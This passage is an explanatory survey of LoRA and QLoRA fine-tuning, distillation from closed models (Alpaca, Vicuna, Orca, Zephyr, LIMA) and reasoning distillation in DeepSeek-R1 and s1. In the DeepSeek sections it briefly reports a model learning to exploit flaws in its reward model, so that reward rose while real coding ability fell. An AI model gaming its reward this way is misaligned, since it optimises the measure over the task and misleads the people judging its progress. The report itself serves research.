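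The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up about 33.5 GB when stored at 4.127 bits per parameter. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned it in under 48 GB, the memory of one professional GPU, and estimated that full 16-bit fine-tuning would need more than 780 GB. They fine-tuned the 33-billion-parameter version on a 24 GB consumer card in less than 12 hours.

The compression had little effect on accuracy. Over four sizes of LLaMA and two training sets, QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and 16-bit LoRA averaged 53.0%. The adapter apparently learns to make up for much of the rounding error while it learns the task. To match full fine-tuning, however, Dettmers and colleagues had to attach adapters to all the model's main matrices, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which carry information from one token to another. Extra adapters add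 little memory. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter took 26 MB, compared with about 5 GB for the compressed weights. Dettmers and colleagues lacked the resources to check whether QLoRA, which became famous for its use on models with 33 and 65 billion parameters, matches full fine-tuning at those sizes.

People still use QLoRA. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses the same 4-bit method to fine-tune a Mistral model to predict what proteins do.

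### Guanaco and its judge

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers. After 24 hours of training on one GPU, the largest reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. However, the benchmark had only 80 prompts, and GPT-4 graded the answers.

GPT-4 compared each Guanaco answer with ChatGPT's and scored both out of ten. It tended to favour whichever answer came first. Guanaco got 96.7% of ChatGPT's score in one order and 101.9% in the other, and the headline figure of 99.3% is the average of the two, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much more highly than people did, with an Elo rating of 1348 compared with 1176 from human raters. Its judgements of individual answers agreed only weakly with the human majority. On a larger set of 953 prompts, GPT-4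 rated ChatGPT slightly above Guanaco.

Human raters preferred Guanaco to ChatGPT by an even wider margin than the automated judge did, but they also rated the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco almost level with the 65-billion-parameter one, at 1010 and 1023. On MMLU, the small model scored 36.6% and the large one 62.2%. The human ratings therefore probably reflect how pleasant and well organised an answer is much more than what the model knows. The raters also often disagreed with one another.

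Fine-tuning did not add to the large model's knowledge either. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% on MMLU before any tuning, 1.2 points more than Guanaco. When the researchers asked Guanaco to factorise 1833, which is 3 × 13 × 47, it called the number prime and then listed factors that multiply to 306. In a day on one GPU, QLoRA had turned a base model into a chatbot that people enjoyed using. This was a real achievement in 2023, but it was weak evidence that an open model had caught up with ChatGPT.

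### Where LoRA falls short

Both founding papers reported that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues ran a harder test with Llama 2 7B. They taught it programming and mathematics in two ways: by continuing pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or web pages, and by instruction tuning on roughly 100 million tokens of questions and answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256. The table gives the best scores at rank 256.

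| Training | Test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | HumanEval (programming) | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematics | GSM8K (school maths) | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths instructions | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on raw text, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the amount of data grew. After 20 billion tokens of code, it performed about as well as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. When trained on instructions, LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning, though for code it did so only at the highest rank. Rank 16, a far more common choice, reached 35.8%.

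LoRA did preserve more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning. After training on code instructions, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, while a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when the models fitted their new task equally well, although it could forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still lost a good deal of earlier ability, and adding a penalty on harmful changes recovered about four percentage points.

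Thinking Machines looked for a general rule behind such results by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank LoRA followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA followed it at first, then fell behind as if the adapter had run out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

A rough calculation shows when an adapter might be too small for its training data. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and typical training text carries around one bit of information per token. Memorising 50 million tokens of instruction data would therefore take at most 25 million trained parameters, close to the size of a rank-8 adapter on Llama 2 7B. Memorising 20 billion tokens would take up to 10 billion, more than the whole model has. These are upper limits,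 because useful learning needs much less capacity than memorisation, but they suggest why LoRA works well for instruction data and less well for the much larger dataset.

By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning is an easy case for LoRA. In the common methods, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but receives only one score, which provides about one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on that model has 3 million parameters. In the experiments, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such training. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, using about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero, but the largest models in its reinforcement-learning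 tests had 8 billion parameters. If the prediction holds, reinforcement learning will need much less memory.

LoRA also has to be set up properly. Adapting only the attention matrices, as the 2021 paper did, worked noticeably worse than adapting the larger matrices that process each token separately, even with about the same number of trained values. The best learning rate was about ten times the one for full fine-tuning. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when each update used many examples. Some older reports of LoRA doing badly may come from people who got one of these settings wrong.

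### The 2026 comparisons

Newer and better-controlled experiments found that LoRA performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found no difference. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared the two methods on nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. The researchers work at Baseten, which tunes models for customers. Across 72 matched pairs, LoRA never achieved a lower loss than full fine-tuning, but the median LoRA run achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, LoRA achieved 97% to 100%.

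*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews older evidence that supports the same conclusion. A 2022 comparison found that earlier claims of parity with full fine-tuning had often used the same data to pick the best checkpoint and to report its score, which inflates the score. With separate data and 10 to 20 repeats, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Most people who can't afford full fine-tuning would still gladly accept these gaps.

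O'Neill and colleagues also disagree with Thinking Machines about the learning rate. They put LoRA's best rate at around 33 times that of full fine-tuning. Part of the difference may come from their short runs of 5,000 examples, since Thinking Machines had noticed that very short runs favour a higher multiple, around 15. O'Neill and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during training, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. The exact figure matters little, because a single rate of 0.001 worked almost as well as the best rate on every model O'Neill and colleagues tested. At three times that rate, however, Llama 3.1 8B ended up no better than the untuned model in 16 runs.

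Their adapters were much bigger than the early ones, at 3% to 13% of the model's parameters, compared with about 0.01% when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3. Raising the rank improved results up to a rank of about 64.

LoRA can therefore replace full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, and for modest training sets that mostly teach a model how to use what it knows. It works poorly for adding a large body of new knowledge, such as an unfamiliar language or billions of tokens of specialist code. Groups that can afford to train every parameter, or the developers of the base models, still have to do that work.

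### Small files

An adapter is also easy to store and share. An adapter with 20 million parameters takes up about 40 MB at 16 bits per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter model it modifies takes up 14 GB. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB if stored as one shared model plus 100 adapters, but 35 TB if stored as separate models. A server can keep many adapters in memory with one copy of the base model and process requests for different adapters together. Anyone who receives an adapter needs the same base model, because the adapter only stores corrections to that model's weights.

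Some adapters are much larger. When O'Neill and colleagues adapted every expert in an 80-billion-parameter model at rank 64, the adapter had about 8.9 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up nearly 18 GB, more than an entire 7-billion-parameter model.

Anyone with suitable hardware can now follow a ready-made procedure for LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the Thinking Machines study, explains how to reproduce the study's results with a free software library. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze describes adding the method to prime-rl, a reinforcement learning tool. LoRA is also used beyond open models. According to *ALTO* (2026), Azure OpenAI, Amazon and Google all sell fine-tuning services based on it.

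## What did open models gain from ChatGPT's outputs?

In 2023, developers could spend a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open base model on ChatGPT's outputs and get a chatbot that followed instructions and sounded a lot like ChatGPT. The model could also learn narrow skills this way, but it gained little general knowledge. Better base models supplied much of what was missing, although later post-training has also added more than the 2023 research would suggest.

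### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation is older than chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to transfer what a large network has learned to one small enough to deploy. The small network trains on the large one's probabilities as well as on the correct answers, because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, a good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of being a carrot.

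Numbers that small barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues first made them larger. A network computes a score zᵢ for each option i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Tanzania is" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher gives Dodoma, the right answer, a probability of 0.90, Dar es Salaam 0.09 and Arusha 0.01. At T = 2, the same scores give about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the ranking of the wrong answers influences the student much more.

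If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, the loss is

L = −T² · Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T) − λ log q_c(1)

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer c a low probability, and a small weight λ generally worked best. Raising the temperature T scales the first term's gradients by about 1/T², and the factor T² cancels this.

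On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it also learned from the probabilities the large one gave to each digit. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

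Closed services mostly withhold these probabilities, so a customer has to train on sampled text. For n sampled answers y₁ to yₙ to the same prompt, the loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σₖ log q(yₖ) = −Σᵢ fᵢ log qᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the samples that contain token i. The student minimises this loss by making q equal to f. As the number of samples grows, f approaches p, so enough text eventually teaches the student the teacher's distribution.

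Small samples often miss rare answers. Ten samples might contain Dodoma nine times and Dar es Salaam once, so the student would learn probabilities of 0.9 for Dodoma, 0.1 for Dar es Salaam and 0 for Arusha. If Arusha's true probability is 1%, the chance that it is missing from ten samples is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In a thousand samples it would appear about ten times, give or take three. A single query that returned probabilities would give all three numbers exactly.

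The same reasoning applies to whole answers, as Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, shows by splitting the loss in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right depends only on the teacher. Training can therefore reduce only the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

Most real data sets contain just one answer per prompt. Training still works because the student uses the same parameters for every prompt, so thousands of questions answered once each can teach it how to answer similar ones. But a single answer doesn't show how much probability the teacher gave it. If the teacher happens to produce "Dar es Salaam", the student is trained as if that answer had a probability of 100%.

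### Self-Instruct: a model writes its own lessons

Anyone collecting answers also needs a large and varied supply of prompts. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a model write both. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one example, and ran this loop on GPT-3:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model in earlier rounds, and prompt the model to write new ones.
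2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Have the model write an example. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the answer. For classification it picks the answer first and then writes an input to fit, because otherwise the examples become lopsided. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
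4. Discard instructions that share too much wording with one already in the pool or that mention things a text model can't handle, such as images. Add the rest to the pool and repeat.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

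GPT-3 was both teacher and student here, so its only outside source of knowledge was the 175 seed tasks. Before fine-tuning, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Most of the gain probably came from getting it to use abilities it already had.

Wang and colleagues improved the result further by keeping the instructions but having text-davinci-003, a newer and stronger OpenAI model, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 fine-tuned on these answers did 10% better in human evaluation than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own. Adding more data generated by GPT-3 helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions.

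### From Alpaca to Zephyr

LLaMA's release gave researchers a capable base model they could train themselves. Four well-known projects followed within eight months. The costs below are the developers' own figures and exclude the cost of the base models.

| Model | Base model | Training data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, March 2023 | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003 | Under $500 for data and $100 for training |
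| Vicuna, March 2023 | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared | About $300 for training |
| Orca, June 2023 | LLaMA 13B | About 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, with explanations | About 200 hours on 20 GPUs |
| Zephyr, October 2023 | Mistral 7B | About 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's ratings of answers to 64,000 prompts | 2 to 4 hours on 16 GPUs |

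Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a simpler version of the Self-Instruct loop, with text-davinci-003 as the teacher. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and the teacher's in 89. The result surprised the researchers, who warned that their test might be too small and narrow. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

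LMSYS, a group of university researchers, built *Vicuna* (2023) without paying for answers. They downloaded about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Unlike Alpaca's data, which had only single questions and answers, these conversations contained real users' questions and exchanges of several turns. When GPT-4 graded both models' answers, Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's.

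Microsoft researchers built Orca on the idea that short answers show a student model too little of how the teacher model reached them. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step and trained Orca on the explanations. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT's, though GPT-4 scored much higher. The questions had known answers, so Orca could not have gained these points by sounding confident.

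Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first trained on dialogues from GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 as a judge. Four models answered each of 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every answer. The team paired the highest-scoring answer, y⁺, with one of the other three at random, y⁻, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ( β log[q(y⁺)/q₀(y⁺)] − β log[q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻)] )

Here q₀ is the model at the start of this stage, q is the model as it trains, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. When the team skipped the first stage and used DPO directly on the base model, the result was terrible, so GPT-4's preferences helped only once the model could hold a conversation.

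Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, estimates that an AI model's judgement costs less than a cent per prompt, while a person's costs between one dollar and more than ten. He also thinks models only became reliable enough to produce or supervise post-training data with GPT-4. Zephyr's dialogues are some evidence for this. GPT-3.5 had written 1.47 million of them, and a model trained on the full set got capital letters wrong and would say it had no personal experiences when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals and kept only about 200,000 dialogues.

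### Style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) examined the claim that cheap copies were catching up with ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of this data was ChatGPT output that people had already put online, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

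About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and models trained on its outputs for 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them.

The researchers then ran standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions. On these, the models trained on the broad collection did no better than their own base models, and sometimes did worse. More ChatGPT data didn't help. Their scores on Natural Questions, a test made up of factual questions, were:

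| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31.

The copies' style, meanwhile, became almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the copy with the most training and 83% for ChatGPT itself when given the same prompt again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the best copy answered a question about two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

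Gudibande and colleagues argued that the imitation datasets were too small to teach so much knowledge. LLaMA 7B had trained on about a trillion tokens of text, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. They also suggested that imitation might make a weak model less truthful. If a student model lacks the knowledge behind a teacher model's answer, one example won't supply it but can train the student to answer confidently anyway. The researchers got this idea from others, including OpenAI's John Schulman, and didn't test it separately.

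The copies also produced less toxic text than their base models, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. For a group with a strong base model, imitation could save much expensive human labelling. Gudibande and colleagues therefore saw some value in it, although their paper is titled "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs".

### Why the early scores were so flattering

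Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher came from only 179 comparisons, so the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 43% to 58%. LMSYS also considered the test questions too easy, because good chatbots could all answer them well enough that people struggled to tell the answers apart.

LMSYS wanted harder questions, so it had GPT-4 write candidates and kept 80. GPT-4 also graded the answers, although LMSYS noticed that it was not very good at judging programming and mathematics. The group called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. Even so, the figure of 90% of ChatGPT's quality helped persuade many people that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

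Crowd workers who rate answers often lack the expertise or time to check a confident one. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming questions because their raters could not reliably judge them. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd's, but agreement between human and automated judges is weak evidence that either is right, because both may reward the same style.

Zephyr's results have a similar weakness. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 70 billion parameters, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers in Zephyr's training data, so the score may partly reflect how well Zephyr learned to match GPT-4's preferences. On AlpacaEval, also graded by GPT-4, Zephyr was about level with GPT-3.5, although Tunstall and colleagues found it much worse than closed models at mathematics and coding.

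### A thousand examples and what they prove

In *LIMA*, also published in May, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a good chatbot without copying a closed model. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

On 300 test prompts, human raters found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 times as much data from the same source did not improve results, but more varied prompts and better answers did. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share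 of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It would explain the results of Gudibande and colleagues. If fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge and abilities the base model already has, ChatGPT's conversations could change how LLaMA answered without adding much to its knowledge. LIMA's results also suggest that, for ordinary conversation, ChatGPT's outputs were a cheaper alternative to careful human writing but weren't necessary.

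However, LIMA's main evidence was a preference test, the kind of test that hid the weaknesses of the ChatGPT copies. It shows that a model can learn to give pleasing answers from very little data, but it is much weaker evidence on whether more fine-tuning could improve mathematics or programming. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that such good examples are hard to write on a large scale.

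The Natural Questions results show that fine-tuning can improve a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten questions and answers and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more in the same style. Training on this targeted data closed 5 points of the smaller LLaMA's 14-point gap with ChatGPT and 7 points of the larger one's 11-point gap.

Some of that improvement may have come from the format of the answers. The test gives credit only for exact matches, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer in just a few words. A model trained on long conversations could lose marks for putting a correct answer in a full sentence. The 6,000 new questions also seem unlikely to have covered many of the facts in the test. The targeted data therefore probably helped LLaMA give facts it had already learned, so the result fits the hypothesis better than it first appears to.

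*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) makes a fairer comparison, between a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one trained on the same number of examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better, both for school mathematics and for questions that require combining several facts. A general chatbot style is therefore not enough to bring out everything a base model can do. The task examples may have taught a new skill or made an existing one usable. The result doesn't settle which, but the benefit is the same for someone choosing training data.

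### Did better base models close the gap?

Gudibande and colleagues recommended working on better base models. Their evidence was limited because they used model size as a proxy for quality and tested no model above 13 billion parameters, but developments over the next year mostly supported their recommendation.

Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, came out four months after the study. Zephyr scored 61.4% on MMLU, while a version of Vicuna with 33 billion parameters scored 59.2%. Among other chat models of Zephyr's size, MPT-Chat scored 37.6% and StableLM-Tuned scored 24.4%, which is about what guessing would give. Their developers had also fine-tuned them on other models' outputs, so much of the difference probably came from the base models. But the base model doesn't explain all of it, because Mistral's own chat version of Mistral 7B scored only 55.4%.

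Open models made a larger advance in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the original GPT-4. Meta had trained a much stronger base model and also done more post-training, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

Other evidence suggests that later post-training did more than adjust a model's style. OpenAI's o1 was much better at mathematics and programming than the company's earlier models, and OpenAI attributed the improvement largely to reinforcement learning. Open developers also began to use far more post-training data. Lambert estimates that Alpaca's data set had about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3's in 2024 had about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning data set from 2025, had about 10 billion.

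Gudibande and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the methods of the time. They thought more capable base models or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" might close the gap, but doubted that the second was practical. OpenThoughts 3 is more than 60 times the size of the largest dataset they tried. They also noted that they had trained only on ChatGPT's text, and that a closed model might help more as a source of feedback. Five months later, Zephyr's developers used GPT-4 for feedback.

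## Why did distilling reasoning work better?

In 2025, developers began training open models on the reasoning that reasoning models write out before they answer. These open models improved a great deal at mathematics and programming, while most of the 2023 models trained to imitate ChatGPT had not. The written reasoning gave the newer models a method to learn as well as an answer. But the base models had also improved and the data sets had grown, so the written reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

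### What a reasoning trace contains

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, print one of the traces they used as training data. The problem is to find the positive integer n that makes the minimum of a certain sum of square roots a whole number. In the trace, the model treats the sum as the length of a path and finds that its minimum is √(n⁴ + 289). It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps and finds no error. It factorises 289 in two ways, rejects one because it would make n zero, gets n = 12 from the other, and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is 145².

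A student trained only on the question and the number 12 would have to learn to get from one to the other in a single step. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so the student has little chance of solving such a problem before it writes the first token of the answer, and it would mostly memorise answers instead. With the trace, each token follows from the previous ones by a small step, which the student may well be able to learn. The student also sees how to check a result and recover from a mistake, which solutions written by people often leave out.

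Another advantage of mathematics and programming problems is that a computer can check the answers. A developer can sample several traces for each problem and discard those with wrong answers. Developers could not filter the ShareGPT conversations this way. The check is imperfect, since a model can reach the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning.

### R1-Zero: reasoning without a teacher's traces

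Someone had to produce the first reasoning traces, and OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. DeepSeek got them from R1-Zero, a model it made by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model.

For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. An automatic check gave each one a reward of 1 or 0. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in a marked section. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others in its group:

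Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the proper format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to A. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

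During training, Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. The score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had rewarded only correctness and format, so the model presumably learned to check its work because checked attempts were right more often.

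R1-Zero may still have learned indirectly from other models, because the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a test, Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that wasn't trained on a reasoning model's traces, but the experiment can't show how much of R1-Zero's far higher score came from its base model's data.

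The size of the base model also mattered. In early experiments with a general 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, longer answers became repetitive and AIME scores hardly changed. The method began to work well at 32 billion parameters and above.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to check answers. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In one run, the reward kept rising while the language model's programming score fell, because the language model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore relied on automatic checks for reasoning problems.

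### From R1-Zero to 800,000 examples

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at following instructions. To fix this, Guo and colleagues built R1 in four stages, and the third produced the data for distillation:

1. They collected thousands of correct and readable traces from R1-Zero. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and the team fine-tuned the base model on the result.
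2. They applied RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They sampled several traces per problem from this model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning with both automatic checks and reward models. They used the reward models for preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to more exploitation.

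R1's AIME score was 59.0% after the first stage, 74.0% after the second, 78.1% after the third and 79.8% after the last. The last stage mainly improved conversation, raising R1's score on the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6%.

All this training cost about $294,000 in rented GPU time, including $202,000 for R1-Zero and only $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. This excludes the base model, which cost far more. The fine-tuning examples average about 5,400 tokens, so the whole set has around 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set Gudibande and colleagues tried.

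### Students from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table compares them with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
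|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

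The 32-billion-parameter student came closer to its teacher than the table suggests, because the reasoning traces came from the model at the end of the second stage. That model scored 74.0% on AIME, only 1.4 points more than the student. After fine-tuning on the same examples, DeepSeek's base model beat the second-stage model by about four points. Discarding the wrong answers may have helped, since the remaining examples were more accurate than the model that generated them.

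The smallest student beat GPT-4o easily at contest mathematics but lost to it on science questions and programming. Size mattered less above 14 billion parameters, at least on AIME, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without the teacher. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, or over five million attempts at their settings. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled version reached 72.6% and 57.2%. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions the model already finds, whereas a trace from a much stronger model can contain one the student would almost never have found by itself.

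This comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the work of training the teacher, a 671-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. A student that copies the teacher's reasoning traces also has no obvious way to become much better than the teacher. The two methods can be combined, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially, but left that work to others.

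### How far a thousand traces go

Two weeks after R1's release, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how few traces a good base model needs. They gathered about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, while Gemini scored 60.0%.

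Alibaba had already given this Qwen model ordinary post-training, so it had seen plenty of questions with good answers. Its improvement after training on 1,000 traces is therefore fairly strong evidence that long reasoning itself was what it had lacked. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still did worse than the fine-tuned model, because it couldn't use one attempt to correct another.

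They could also make the new model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it recounted and found three. The method raised the AIME score to 56.7%, though the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

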